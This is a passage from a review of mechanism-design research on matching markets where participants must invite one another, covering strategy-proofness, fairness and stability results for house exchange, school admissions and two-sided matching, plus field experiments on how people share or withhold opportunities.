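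They and Yang and colleagues therefore test the smallest possible extension, to groups in which at most one pair of members are strangers. For stability, the chain of Ida, Jan and Kay is enough, because Ida and Kay are its only strangers. As in the proof that efficiency is impossible, the mechanism has to let Jan swap with Ida, or he would hide Kay. Ida can then claim that she prefers her own house to his. If nobody trades after this report, all three can object together, because Ida and Kay would gain by swapping and Jan would lose nothing. The mechanism therefore has to give Ida her first choice, so she gains by lying.

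If only complete components can object, the argument fails when Ida lies. Ida and Kay don't know each other, and Jan can't join them to connect them, so the mechanism may leave all three with their own houses. In that case, lying keeps Ida from getting Jan's house.

Song and colleagues use an example with four agents in the line 3–1–2–4, of whom the moderator knows 1 and 2. Agent 1 likes 4's house best, then 2's. Agent 2 wants only 3's house, and agents 3 and 4 each want only 1's. Either 1 and 4 can swap, or 1, 2 and 3 can trade in a cycle that gives 2 her first choice and 1 her second. Only the cycle remains if 2 hides 4, and only the swap remains if 1 hides 3. So whichever trade an optimal mechanism picks when everyone is present, 1 or 2 would have done better by hiding a friend.

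This argument has a gap. Song and colleagues define the group as the agents whose houses change. When agent 1 hides agent 3, the only possible change is a swap between 1 and 4, who are not neighbours and so don't form a connected group. Under this definition, the mechanism may leave everyone with their own house, and 1 then has no reason to hide 3. The proof works if agent 2 counts as part of the group because she connects 1 and 4, as Jan does in the argument about stability.

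Even without this gap, the result would not rule out other guarantees, because it concerns one way of strengthening the properties, which is to allow groups with more strangers in them. An organiser could instead let the initial participants trade with one another by TTC, and then run Swap With Neighbors among everybody else. This is strategy-proof, because nobody's invitations affect the trades between the initial participants, and the argument for Swap With Neighbors covers the rest. No group of initial participants could object to the result, even if they were all strangers to one another, which Swap With Neighbors and Leave and Share don't guarantee. But an initial participant and a friend she invited might both wish they could swap, so the mechanism isn't stable under complete components, and neither guarantee is stronger than the other.

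Such a mechanism would be a poor choice for an organiser who wants a larger market, because the initial participants would gain nothing by inviting anyone. Other guarantees might be more useful, but the one that Zhang and Tang claimed for people on the same line down from the organiser conflicts with strategy-proofness.

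## Schools, students and couples when participants must be invited, 2022 to 2026

In a house exchange, a newcomer brings a house, so people who invite a friend may end up with a better house themselves. In college admissions, the organiser already has all the places, so each newcomer adds competition for them. Cho, Todo and Yokoo (2022), in *Two-Sided Matching over Social Networks*, were the first to study invitations in such markets. Their motivating case is a food bank, which matches people in need with shops, restaurants and food companies. People in need often hear little about the help on offer, and a website reaches few of them, so the food bank would like its clients to tell others. But clients have little reason to do so if it means a smaller share for them.

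In the model, the moderator knows every college, how many seats it has and how it ranks students, but can reach only some students directly, and the others must be invited. Links may be one-way. As in a house exchange, students report a ranking and choose which friends to invite. Strategy-proofness means that no student can gain by misreporting the ranking or by leaving friends uninvited.

### One seat and two students

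Suppose the moderator knows Sam, and only Sam can invite Tess. The only college has one seat. Both students want it, and the college ranks Tess above Sam.

A modest requirement is that a student and a college who rank each other first should be matched. DA and TTC both meet it. In this example, if Sam invites Tess, she and the college rank each other first, so she must get the seat. If he doesn't, he is the only student the college can choose, so he and the college rank each other first and he must get the seat. Sam therefore gains by not inviting Tess, so no strategy-proof mechanism can meet the requirement in every market.

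The moderator could instead guarantee such matches only for students she knows directly. Sam then gets the seat when Tess is absent, so he must also get it when she is present; otherwise he would gain by not inviting her. But the college prefers Tess, so she has justified envy toward him. Even with this weaker guarantee, a strategy-proof mechanism can't rule out justified envy.

Cho and colleagues also consider an intermediate guarantee for every student whom no single person could keep out of the market. These students are directly below the moderator in the diffusion critical tree. One person can't take this guarantee away by not inviting others, but several people can if they agree to.

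### Envy that doesn't count

Since Sam could have kept Tess out, Cho and colleagues suggest that her envy toward him shouldn't count. They call a matching fair with respect to network if nobody has justified envy toward anyone except their own critical parents. A looser version, fairness with respect to distance, also disregards envy toward anyone fewer invitations away from the moderator.

A third student, Rosa, shows how much the two versions differ. The moderator knows Rosa and Sam, and Sam can invite Tess. Two colleges, Elm and Oak, have one seat each. All three students prefer Elm to Oak, and both colleges rank Tess first, then Rosa, then Sam. If both seats are to be filled, one student has to go without:

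- If it is Rosa, she has justified envy toward Sam, who is not her critical parent.
- If it is Tess, she has justified envy toward Rosa, who could not have kept her out.
- If it is Sam, he can hide Tess. There are then two students for two seats, so he gets one.

A strategy-proof mechanism therefore can't be fair with respect to network and also fill every college that a student without a place would accept. It has to leave a seat empty, let Rosa keep a seat at the expense of Tess, or let Sam keep one at the expense of Rosa.

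Letting Sam outrank Tess is easy to defend because he would not have told her otherwise, so she loses nothing she could have had. This defence doesn't apply to Rosa, who did nothing for Tess and had no power over her. Fairness with respect to distance favours Rosa only because she happens to know the moderator. In a food bank, the people furthest from the organiser may well have the greatest need, and they would have the lowest priority.

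The local envy-freeness of Takeshima and colleagues, described earlier, leads to nearly the opposite judgement. It counts only envy between acquaintances, so it counts Tess's envy of her friend Sam, who has a seat, but not her envy of Rosa, a stranger who also has one. Under fairness with respect to network, only her envy of Rosa counts. The judgements differ because local envy-freeness is about which unfairness people notice, and fairness with respect to network is about which unfairness an organiser has to accept in order to reach people at all.

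Takeshima and colleagues also propose capping the number of people who may justifiably envy any one student. They argue that a student whom many others envy usually has a very low priority at her school, which undermines trust in the system. Fairness with respect to distance has no such cap, so a college's lowest-ranked student may hold a seat to which a hundred people further out have a better claim.

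### Three mechanisms

Cho and colleagues propose three strategy-proof mechanisms. In the one-shot college-offering mechanism, each college makes offers only to safe students. A student is safe at a college if everyone it ranks above her either does not want a place there, is one of her critical parents, or has her as a critical parent. If a college has more safe students than seats, it chooses those closest to the moderator. Each student then accepts her best offer, and the procedure ends.

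A student can't make herself safe by hiding a friend. The students who threaten her don't depend on her for their invitations, so she can't keep them out. A friend who depends on her alone for his invitation was never a threat, so keeping him out doesn't help her. A friend who can also hear of the market from somebody else may move to another branch of the critical tree, but if he was a threat before, he remains one. Such a move could help in house exchange, where the branches determined who could trade with whom, but here they determine only who competes with whom.

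The rule's drawback is that it can leave seats empty. In the example, Tess is safe at both colleges, but she keeps Rosa from being safe, and Rosa keeps Sam from being safe. Tess gets two offers and accepts Elm, so Oak stays empty although Rosa and Sam would both go there. The rule can leave far more seats empty than this. Suppose the moderator knows ten students, none of whom has anyone to invite, and every college ranks the same student first. If she would accept any of the colleges, she is the only student who is safe anywhere, so the colleges admit only her, however many seats they have. Such a rule would probably be impractical for a food bank.

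Sequential DA matches students with colleges in groups, by their distance from the moderator. It first runs DA for the students the moderator knows directly, then for the students two steps away with the seats that remain, and so on. Sequential TTC does the same with the version of TTC for colleges, in which each student points to her favourite college and each college points to the student it ranks highest. Inviting a friend can't hurt a student under either mechanism, because the friend is in a later group and can't affect the earlier ones. In the example, both mechanisms give Elm to Rosa and Oak to Sam, and Tess gets nothing although both colleges rank her first.

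The table shows what each mechanism guarantees in every market.

| Mechanism | Whom a student may justifiably envy | Use of seats | Student and college who rank each other first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot college-offering | only her critical parents | no guarantee | matched if no single person could keep the student out |
| Sequential DA | only students closer to the moderator | no seat stays empty if a student would prefer it to what she has | matched if the moderator knows the student |
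| Sequential TTC | anyone | Pareto efficient for the students | matched if the moderator knows the student |

If the moderator knows everyone, the last two mechanisms are DA and TTC, with the usual choice between avoiding envy and letting students swap.

Cho and colleagues compare thirteen properties and show, for each mechanism, that replacing any one of its guarantees with the next stronger property would break another guarantee. They note that a future mechanism might still achieve a guarantee whose strength falls between two of these properties.

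The groups must be ordered by distance in the network itself, not in the critical tree, because otherwise a student could gain by not inviting someone. Suppose the moderator knows two students, and both of them know a third. Neither can keep the third out alone, so the tree places him directly below the moderator, in the first group. If one of the two doesn't invite him, he can be reached only through the other, and the tree moves him to the second group. The student who didn't invite him then has one fewer rival.

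### Friends who agree to keep quiet

Strategy-proofness only prevents manipulation by one person acting alone. Suppose Rosa and Sam both know Tess and Uli, who can hear of the market only from them. Rosa and Tess want only Elm, which ranks Tess above Rosa. Sam and Uli want only Oak, which ranks Uli above Sam. Under the one-shot mechanism, Tess and Uli get the seats. Neither Rosa nor Sam can change this alone, because the other would still spread the news, but if both keep quiet, both get a seat. Cho and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any mechanism that gives the same guarantee to students whom no single person could keep out. Sequential DA and sequential TTC avoid it because Rosa and Sam choose first whether or not they spread the news.

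Another kind of collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose Sam is sure of a seat, and two of his friends want the only other one. Whichever friend would get it, Sam can give it to the other by not inviting the first, without losing his own. He could do this as a favour or for money. A mechanism can't stop him if it guarantees his seat and fills the other one.

These mechanisms also don't reward participants for inviting others. Under sequential DA, Sam does equally well whether or not he invites Tess, so even a slight inconvenience would be reason enough not to. Unlike the seller in an auction, the moderator collects no money with which to pay for invitations.

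### Lies that anyone could spot

Because strategy-proofness requires giving up so much, Troyan and Morrill proposed a weaker condition in 2020. A mechanism is not obviously manipulable if no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than the truth, considering everything that other people might report. A lie may still help in some situations. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) justifies looking at these two cases on the grounds that they are likely to be the most salient to people. Someone who doesn't fully understand a mechanism may still see the best and worst that could happen.

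In an ordinary housing market, the condition is easy to meet. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026) prove in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* that a mechanism meets it if it is individually rational and leaves no two agents who would both gain by swapping what they received. If every other agent likes their own house best, nobody will trade, so an agent can't count on more than her own house, whatever she reports. An honest agent never does worse than that, so lying can't improve her worst case. If the owner of her favourite house wants hers, and everyone else wants to stay put, the two must swap. An honest agent can therefore get her favourite house, so lying can't improve her best case either.

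The same reasoning applies to house exchange by invitation. In the chain of Ida, Jan and Kay, Jan may gain under TTC by hiding Kay. But he could be left with his own house whether or not he hides Kay, and he could get his favourite house without hiding anyone. So TTC is not obviously manipulable in this setting, although it is not strategy-proof.

When people compete for seats, the condition is harder to meet. Hamasaki, Todo and Yokoo (2025), in *Strategy-Proofness and Non-Obvious Manipulability of Top-Trading-Cycles with Strategic Invitations*, show that three of the impossibility results survive if it replaces strategy-proofness:

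- No mechanism that is not obviously manipulable can always match a student and a college who rank each other first.
- None can rule out all justified envy and also guarantee such matches for students whom the moderator knows.
- None can be fair with respect to network and also fill every college that a student without a place would accept.

The proofs use the same examples. When Sam and Tess compete for one seat, Sam is certain to get it if he doesn't invite her, but he may get nothing if he does. He doesn't need to know her ranking or understand the mechanism to see this. Jan had no such certainty, because Ida might not want his house. In the example with Rosa, Sam is sure of a seat if he doesn't invite Tess, because only two students then compete for two seats.

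### When TTC is safe for students

Hamasaki and colleagues also ask when TTC itself would work if the network is a tree with the moderator at the top. It is strategy-proof if every student outranks all of her descendants at every college. Colleges then never point to her descendants while she is still waiting, so her descendants can't trade before she has her place, and hiding them doesn't change which place she gets. In most markets, such rankings would occur only by coincidence. They might arise if colleges ranked applicants by how early they applied, since people can't apply before they hear about the market.

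Hamasaki and colleagues state a wider condition, and claim that TTC is strategy-proof exactly when it holds. It lets a student's descendants outrank her at a college that has more seats than people ranked above her, since she can be sure of a seat there. But this exception fails in a market with the same three students. Elm now has two seats and ranks Tess first, then Sam, then Rosa. Oak has one seat and ranks Rosa first, then Sam, then Tess. Rosa prefers Elm, while Sam and Tess prefer Oak. The condition holds because only Tess outranks Sam at Elm, which has two seats, and Sam outranks Tess at Oak.

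If Sam invites Tess, Elm points to her and Oak points to Rosa. Tess wants Oak and Rosa wants Elm, so they trade. Tess gets Oak, and Sam has to take the second seat at Elm. If he hides Tess, Elm points to him, and he makes the same trade with Rosa and gets Oak. Sam is sure of a seat at Elm either way, but inviting Tess gives her the first claim on one, which TTC allows students to exchange for a place elsewhere.

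TTC can also fail to be strategy-proof without being obviously manipulable. This happens if, for every set of colleges that a student would accept, the number of people who outrank her at one or more of them, not counting her descendants, is at least the number of seats at those colleges. These people could take all the seats even if she invited nobody, so hiding friends doesn't improve her worst case, which is getting no place. In the paper's example, a student gets no place if she invites her friend and gets her favourite college if she doesn't. The mechanism still isn't obviously manipulable, because competition is so strong that she might get no place even if she invited nobody.

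Hamasaki and colleagues then construct a mechanism that is not strategy-proof but is not obviously manipulable either. It runs TTC for the students closest to the moderator, then again for everyone up to two steps away, and so on, adopting each new result only if nobody who has invited somebody would be worse off. Students whom the moderator knows directly get nothing unless they invite at least one person. This gives them a strong reason to invite, but excludes those who have nobody to invite. People further out who have invited nobody can take part but have no say in whether a new result replaces the old one, and one of them loses his seat this way in the paper's example. Another student gains by inviting only one of her two friends. The friend she invites then has the first claim at her favourite college and trades it to her, whereas the friend she left out would have taken the seat himself.

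The mechanism doesn't guarantee any form of fairness and may leave seats empty. Hamasaki and colleagues present it as a building block for better mechanisms. Their proof that it passes the test also shows how weak the test is. For anyone the moderator doesn't know, the worst case is that nobody invites them, whatever they report. But people deciding whom to invite have already been invited, so they have no reason to consider this case.

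### When both sides invite

On a dating site, or a platform that matches families with nannies, the organiser doesn't know either side in advance. On a dating site, both men and women can invite people of either sex. Zhao pointed out in 2021 that under DA a man has reason to be wary of inviting anyone, because another man may want the same women, and a woman may go on to invite a man who does.

*Stable Marriage on Networks* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2026) studies this case with mutual links. Its simplest example has one man and two women, here called Anton, Xenia and Yara. The moderator knows Anton and Xenia, who know each other, and only Xenia can invite Yara. Both women want Anton, who prefers Yara. If Xenia invites Yara, DA matches Anton with Yara and leaves Xenia unmatched. Otherwise, it matches him with Xenia.

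A mechanism that lets Xenia keep Anton is not stable, since Anton and Yara would rather have each other. Li and colleagues weaken stability by ignoring such pairs when they are far apart in the network. They call a matching stable within distance k if nobody would prefer being single and no man and woman at most k links apart would both rather be together. Only neighbours can object at k = 1, while friends of friends can too at k = 2, as in Hoefer and Wagner's local stability. If everyone knows everyone, stability within distance 1 is the same as ordinary stability.

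Anton and Yara are two links apart, so stability within distance 2 requires them to be matched once Yara joins. Xenia cannot prevent this by misreporting her ranking, so she gains by not inviting Yara. Any larger k also covers this pair, which leaves only k = 1. Stability between neighbours also becomes impossible if it extends to pairs in which only one can reach the other directly.

Rankings cause a separate problem, because by Roth's theorem no stable mechanism makes truth-telling safe for both sides. Li and colleagues therefore ask for full honesty only from the side that proposes. If the men propose, hiding friends must never get a woman anything that she couldn't also get by inviting everyone and choosing her reported ranking well. She may still have reason to misreport her ranking, but she doesn't need to hide friends.

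The mechanism also can't always give the proposing side its best outcome. Suppose Anton, Xenia, Boris and Yara stand in a line, each knowing only their neighbours, and the moderator knows the first two. Everyone would accept either partner, but Anton prefers Yara, Boris prefers Xenia, Xenia prefers Anton and Yara prefers Boris. Matching Anton with Yara and Boris with Xenia would give both men their first choice, and no two neighbours would object. But Xenia could then get Anton by not inviting Boris, which would also keep Yara out. The mechanism therefore has to match Anton with Xenia and Boris with Yara. Li and colleagues can guarantee that the men won't gain by exchanging partners, but only in groups where every man knows every woman. This example shows that the guarantee can't be extended to all groups, even when only one man and one woman don't know each other.

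### Dynamic Deferred Acceptance

The simplest mechanism with all these properties is DA in which men propose only to their neighbours. Hiding a neighbour then has the same effect as declaring that neighbour unacceptable. But strangers can never match, so some people who could have matched with each other stay unmatched.

Dynamic Deferred Acceptance adds the sharing step from Leave and Share, and both take people in order of their distance from the initial participants.

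1. The first person in the order who is still in the market starts an alliance.
2. Each man in the alliance proposes to his favourite neighbour who hasn't yet rejected him, and she joins if she isn't already a member. Each woman in the alliance keeps her best offer so far and brings in every neighbour whom she would prefer to him. If she has no acceptable offer, she brings in every man she knows and would accept.
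3. When nobody new joins and no man has anyone left to ask, the alliance leaves the market, with its members matched or single.
4. The remaining neighbours of those who left become neighbours of one another, and the next person in the order starts a new alliance.

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with three men and three women. The last two columns show the results under the same rules when the moderator at first knows only Xenia, as in their example, and when he knows only Anton.

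| Person | Knows | Ranking | Proposals to neighbours only | Dynamic DA, starting from Xenia | Dynamic DA, starting from Anton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | Xenia | Xenia, Yara, Zoe | single | Yara | single |
| Boris | Xenia, Carlo | Xenia, Zoe, Yara | Xenia | Xenia | Xenia |
| Carlo | Boris, Yara, Zoe | Zoe, Xenia, Yara | Zoe | Zoe | Zoe |
| Xenia | Anton, Boris, Yara | Carlo, Boris | Boris | Boris | Boris |
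| Yara | Xenia, Carlo | Carlo, Anton, Boris | single | Anton | single |
| Zoe | Carlo | Boris, Carlo, Anton | Carlo | Carlo | Carlo |

Xenia starts the first alliance. She would rather be single than with Anton, and she doesn't know Carlo, so she brings in only Boris. He proposes to her, she accepts, and they leave. Anton and Yara, who were Xenia's other neighbours, and Carlo, who was Boris's, now all know one another.

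Anton is next in the order. Xenia has gone, so he proposes to Yara, who accepts for now and brings in Carlo, whom she likes better. But Carlo proposes to Zoe, who joins and accepts him. Zoe would have preferred Boris, but he has already left. Nobody else joins, so Anton leaves with Yara and Carlo leaves with Zoe. All six people have partners, and the result is the same as under ordinary DA with everyone present.

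An alliance has to include everyone its members already know and would prefer to their partners. Otherwise, two neighbours could end up in different alliances and prefer each other to their partners. This rule makes the mechanism stable within distance 1. It also explains why nobody can gain by hiding friends. People who depend on Anton's invitation can't join any alliance before he does, so they can't affect whom the others have taken before his turn.

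The result depends on where the news starts. If the moderator knows only Anton, Anton has to propose first, and Xenia is the only woman he knows. She rejects him and brings in Boris, and all three leave together, Anton still single. Yara then starts an alliance and brings in Carlo, but he again prefers Zoe. Anton and Yara would have accepted each other, but he had to leave before anyone introduced them. Being close to the moderator can therefore be a disadvantage here, because people who leave early never benefit from introductions, whereas under sequential DA it is always an advantage because it means an earlier choice of seats.

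Li and colleagues give proofs but no simulations, so it is unclear how often the sharing step finds partners for people who would otherwise stay single. The model also assumes that people rank everyone who might join, including those they have never met. On a dating site, Yara would have to form an opinion of Anton as soon as Xenia leaves and they are introduced.

### Participants who don't exist

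Participants may invite too few others, the problem discussed so far, but they may also invent extra ones. *False-name-proof Matching* (Todo and Conitzer, 2013) studies anonymous markets such as selective online courses, where anyone can open several accounts. It also mentions people who apply for asylum under more than one identity. Since the organiser doesn't know them, each item's priority order depends on what applicants report about themselves, such as test scores.

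No rule can work if applicants can claim any score, so Todo and Conitzer assume that people can understate their scores but not overstate them. They distinguish two kinds of fraud using fake accounts. In the first, a fake account can't claim a higher score than its owner could, but the owner may take an item the account receives. In the second, a fake account can claim any score, but its owner can take only what her real account receives, because the college would detect an impostor who tried to enrol. A rule that protects against the second kind also protects against the first.

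DA is safe against both, because a new applicant never makes an existing one better off, but TTC is safe only against the first. Suppose two courses, Logic and Music, have one place each, and there are three possible applicants.

| Course | Ranking of applicants | Gets under TTC if only Bea and Cem apply | Gets under TTC if all three apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Ada, Bea, Cem | Bea | Cem |
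| Music | Cem, Ada, Bea | Cem | Ada |

Ada wants only Music, while Bea and Cem prefer Logic to Music. Without Ada, Logic points to Bea, who takes it, and Cem gets Music. With Ada, Logic points to her and Music points to Cem, so Ada and Cem trade, and Bea gets nothing. Cem can therefore get Logic by inventing Ada, which leaves the place in Music unfilled. Under DA, inventing Ada changes nothing, because Music rejects her in favour of Cem. TTC is safe against this fraud only if the rankings are acyclic, meaning that if one course ranks Ada above Bea and Bea above Cem, every course ranks Ada above Cem. In that case, TTC and DA always give the same result.

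Schools might also invent students. Afacan (2014), in *Fictitious Students Creation Incentives in School Choice Problems*, shows that DA is vulnerable to this whichever side proposes. Take Gale and Shapley's case again, in which Ines prefers North and Omar prefers South, while North prefers Omar and South prefers Ines. When the applicants propose, both get their first choice. Suppose North invents an applicant who applies only to South, with a record that South ranks above Omar's but below Ines's. South rejects Omar, who then applies to North. North drops Ines for him, and she applies to South, which now rejects the invented applicant. Both colleges get their first choice, and the invented applicant has no place, so no unfilled place reveals the fraud.

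Afacan claims only that schools could do this, not that they do. A school district near Boston found 81 students with false addresses in 2011, and one in New York found 41 in 2012. These cases show that false records get through, but not that schools were responsible for them. Under some conditions, the incentive to invent students who end up without a place elsewhere disappears as the market grows.

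If an organiser can't tell invented friends from real ones, a student can gain by inventing a friend when she does better with one, or by hiding a real friend when she does worse. A mechanism that prevents both has to leave her equally well off whether or not the friend joins, so it can't reward her for inviting anyone. Sequential DA meets this condition because the people she brings in choose after her, and a fake account can't get her a seat that she wanted and missed, since a college that rejected her was already full. The stepwise mechanism by Hamasaki and colleagues doesn't meet it, because a student whom the organiser knows but who has no friends to invite can avoid exclusion by opening a second account and inviting it.

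House exchange has some protection against invented participants because each newcomer must offer a house. An organiser who checks ownership can therefore let people benefit from the friends they bring.

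## What field studies and experiments show about sharing and withholding opportunities

The theory rests on the ideas that people keep quiet about an opportunity if a friend might take it from them, and that the opportunities that reach them depend on whom they know. Economists have tested both ideas in the field, though with jobs, techniques and prizes rather than houses.

### Jobs that friends compete for

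Chiplunkar, Kelley and Lane (2024), in *Who Gets the Job?*, worked with 496 final-year students at six private colleges in Mumbai. Every week for six weeks, they offered a 45-minute job finding and summarising articles for 500 rupees (about $6.50). They told a randomly chosen fifth of the students in each course about it and said they could tell others. Each week, they randomly assigned each course one of two rules. Under the first, the informed students had to compete for the job like everyone else. Under the second, they were guaranteed the job if they applied, and only the friends they told had to compete.

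About 18 per cent of the other students heard of the job when the informed students had to compete for it, and about 23 per cent did when the informed students were guaranteed it. So people do withhold news from rivals, but most students heard nothing even when the informed students had no reason to keep quiet. This matters for mechanisms such as sequential DA, which protects students from the friends they invite but doesn't reward them for inviting. The guaranteed job gave similar protection and raised the share of students who heard by less than a third.

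Having an informed friend mattered more. Students who had one were about 25 percentage points more likely to hear of the job than those who had none, with or without competition. Popularity can't explain this, because the researchers picked the informed students at random and accounted for how many friends each student had.

Competition also changed whom people told. The table shows, in percentage points, how a student's chance of hearing from an informed friend depended on the relationship between them.

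| Relationship | Informed friend has to compete | Informed friend is sure of the job |
|---|---|---|
| The student has better grades than the informed friend | −7.5 | +8.5 |
| The two are close friends | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| The two are of the same gender | −5.3 | +5.7 |

Students who had to compete for an opportunity were less likely to tell the friends who were most likely to beat them. Only men showed this pattern for grades. Close friends told each other even when they were rivals.

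Chiplunkar and colleagues describe the choice with a simple condition. A student tells a friend if

η · θ(w) ≥ λ · U(w)

Here U(w) is what a job of quality w is worth to her, and λ is how much the friend would lower her chance of getting it. On the left side, θ(w) is the pleasure of passing on such a job, or the value of the favour she expects in return, and η is how much she cares about this friend. The matching models leave out the left side, so in them any real threat to her chances is enough to keep her quiet. If the student is sure of the job, λ is zero, and the condition implies that she tells everyone she cares about at all. The students told far fewer people. One reason may be that the condition, like the matching models, ignores the effort of telling people. Another may be that 31 per cent of the students said they didn't talk to any friends about jobs.

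Higher pay gives a student more reason to keep a job opening to themselves, because the job is worth more to them, but also more reason to share it, because it makes a better gift. Doubling the pay of jobs with competition left the chance of hearing about them practically unchanged.

The employer also lost out when informed students did not share the opportunity. When the informed students were sure of the job, the other students hired had grades 0.38 standard deviations higher than when the informed students had to compete for it, and the finished work scored 22 per cent higher. Doubling the pay under competition raised the grades of those hired by only 0.08 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that an employer would have to pay nearly six times as much to make up for competition, but this is a rough guide because it assumes that each further rise in pay would help as much as the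 first.

The experiment probably understates how often people would withhold news of a job if they alone controlled it. In the theory, Jan can keep Kay out because nobody else can tell her. In Mumbai, a fifth of each course knew about the job, so students who kept quiet could expect the news to get out anyway. The students also knew that the researchers needed several people, though not how many. But nobody's livelihood depended on 45 minutes of work, and it is hard to say whether people would guard a permanent job more closely or feel a stronger duty to share it.

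### Teaching a technique to competitors

Someone who shares a vacancy may lose it, but someone who teaches a technique loses only the advantage of being one of the few who know it. Hardy and McCasland (2016), in *It Takes Two*, studied how a technique was shared among 417 garment makers in the Ghanaian town of Hohoe and its suburbs. They hired a designer to invent a way of twisting coloured thread into a pattern with the motor of a toy car. The technique was very hard to work out alone but easy to learn from someone who knew it. They invited a random 15 per cent of the makers to a one-day training and gave them the tool.

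Seven weeks later, hardly anyone was using the technique or teaching it, so the researchers started ordering garments that featured it. They paid 35 cedis each, when a plain man's shirt cost about 12. They placed the orders in random waves. Each maker could get only one order, and later orders depended on how much money was left. A trained maker who was still waiting had a reason to hope that the others would be unable to fill their orders, while one who had already received an order had nothing more to lose by helping them.

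Of the trained makers with an order, 54.2 per cent taught the technique to somebody, compared with 2.1 per cent of those without one. The group without orders was small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. According to the abstract of the version published in 2021, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, trained makers with an order taught approximately 400 per cent more of their peers, or about five times as many. This is still a far larger effect than in Mumbai.

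Hardy and McCasland check several other reasons why an order might encourage teaching. Practice doesn't seem to be the explanation, because trained makers with and without orders were equally likely to say they could use the technique, and experts saw no better weaving from makers with larger orders. The effect also wasn't just that teaching is easier while working on an order, since makers who got orders in the first wave went on to teach makers who got theirs in the second. If makers without orders had refused to teach out of resentment, those with an order for one garment should have taught less than those with an order for ten, but they didn't. The researchers accept that no test can fully separate getting an order from leaving the competition, because the two always happened together.

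The larger effect may have to do with whether people knew what to look for. A student in Mumbai who hadn't heard of the job couldn't ask about it, whereas a maker in Hohoe who had an order but no training knew what she was missing and had a reason to find a teacher. Of the untrained makers who received an offer, 68 per cent completed the order. Some bought the woven thread from another maker, but more learned to make it themselves.

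Many makers found a teacher outside their usual circle. On average, a trained maker with an order taught nearly one person with whom she had reported no dealings in the year before the study. This is a problem for socially stable matchings, which last only as long as strangers don't get to know each other. The town had a few hundred makers, many in the same trade associations, and strangers found each other within weeks once they had something to gain.

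Before the experiment, makers who competed for the same customers were more likely to have taught each other something. This pattern disappeared for the technique that the researchers gave out at random. The earlier pattern probably arose because competing makers also tend to have much else in common. Studies that only observe who shares with whom can therefore miss the effect of competition.

How much a person loses by sharing also depends on what she shares. Hardy and McCasland suggest that firms may share a method that makes work safer more readily than a new product that attracts customers. A trial in Bangladesh concerns a sewing machine motor that uses about 75 per cent less electricity. This falls between the two, because lower costs may help a competitor but don't let her offer customers something new. CDEP's *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms* (2025), a research centre's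 note on the trial, concludes that firms learn about technology from other firms.

### Friends who don't come to mind

In the theory, people who don't invite a neighbour leave them out deliberately, to gain something. People may also leave out friends who pose no threat to them. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, found this when the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action recruited interviewers in Malawi's two main cities in 2011. The sample was 767 job applicants, according to *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

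After a half-day of tests, each applicant could refer one friend or relative for a finder's fee. The organisation told some applicants to name a man, told some to name a woman, and let the rest choose. Women made up 38 per cent of the people who applied in response to posters, but only 30 per cent of the people referred by applicants who could choose freely. Women referred women 43 per cent of the time, while men did so only 23 per cent of the time.

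Of the men who had to name a woman, 84 per cent found someone, the same share as among those who had to name a man. The women they found were just as likely to pass the tests. So the men knew suitable women. A map of who knows whom would have shown no shortage of links between men and women, but the men didn't use those links unless somebody asked them to.

The imbalance would persist if people who got in by referral referred others in turn. At these rates, the share of women would fall from 38 per cent to about 31 per cent in the first round and then settle at about 29 per cent, because women refer more men than women.

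A bonus for referring a successful candidate barely changed how often men referred women. Some applicants received a fixed fee of 1,000 or 1,500 kwacha, and others received 500 plus a further 1,300 if their candidate passed. Men who could choose freely referred women 23 per cent of the time for a fixed fee and 21 per cent with the bonus. In an earlier version of the paper (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2016), the bonus made candidates about 20 percentage points more likely to pass when men had to refer another man, but made no difference when they had to refer a woman. The men evidently knew which of their male friends were able, but were less likely to pick them without the bonus. Perhaps they knew less about the women's abilities, or the more able women were harder to persuade.

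The experiment also tested whether rivalry leads people to refer weaker candidates. For some applicants, a candidate passed by scoring above 60, and for others by finishing in the top half. The second rule makes it clear that one person's success is another's failure. Beaman and colleagues found no sign that it led to weaker referrals, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from Mumbai, because the applicants in Malawi earned a fee for naming somebody and the organisation expected to hire at least 200 interviewers over the following year.

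In Arcaute and Vassilvitskii's model of the job market, everyone who has a friend at a firm hears of its vacancies. In Malawi, many women were left out even though they had the right friend. A mechanism that makes it safe to invite everyone wouldn't solve this problem, because the men who left women out gained nothing by doing so.

### New contacts on LinkedIn

A researcher has to change a network to learn whether a person's position in it causes her success. Comparing well-connected people with others isn't enough, because ambitious or sociable people may both make more contacts and find more jobs. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, changed its network through its feature that suggests new contacts. In 2015 and 2019, it tested different versions of this feature on a total of about 20 million members. Some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member, and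 others suggested more people who shared few.

Granovetter had argued that distant acquaintances are especially useful to job seekers, because close friends tend to hear the same news. Earlier large-scale comparisons had suggested that close friends help more, but the experiments with the suggestions mostly supported Granovetter. New contacts with whom members exchanged the fewest messages were the most likely to lead to a job. Each additional contact in common made a job more likely up to about ten, and less likely beyond that.

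A contact in these experiments counted as leading to a job if the member later joined a company where the contact had started at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. This doesn't show that the contact mentioned the vacancy or recommended the member. Distant contacts led to more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while close ones led to more in industries that rely on it less.

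The matching models treat all neighbours alike, so they can't represent any of this. They do explain why a contact with few friends in common might be valuable, since she may be the only route for some news. In Kranton and Minehart's buyer-seller networks, a new link can give one buyer a good at the expense of another. The experiments don't show whether LinkedIn's suggestions similarly helped members get jobs that others would otherwise have had, in which case the market as a whole gained nothing.

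### Paying people to pass the word on

The auction model of 2017 pays people whose invitations mattered. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had used another kind of reward in 2009, when the American defence research agency DARPA placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and challenged teams to find them all. As Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, explain, the MIT team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder got $2,000, the person who had invited the finder got $1,000, the person who had invited that person got $500, and so on. In a chain of r people, the person in position k received

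4,000 / 2^(r − k + 1) dollars

The payments for a balloon always add up to less than $4,000, however long the chain, so the team could never overspend.

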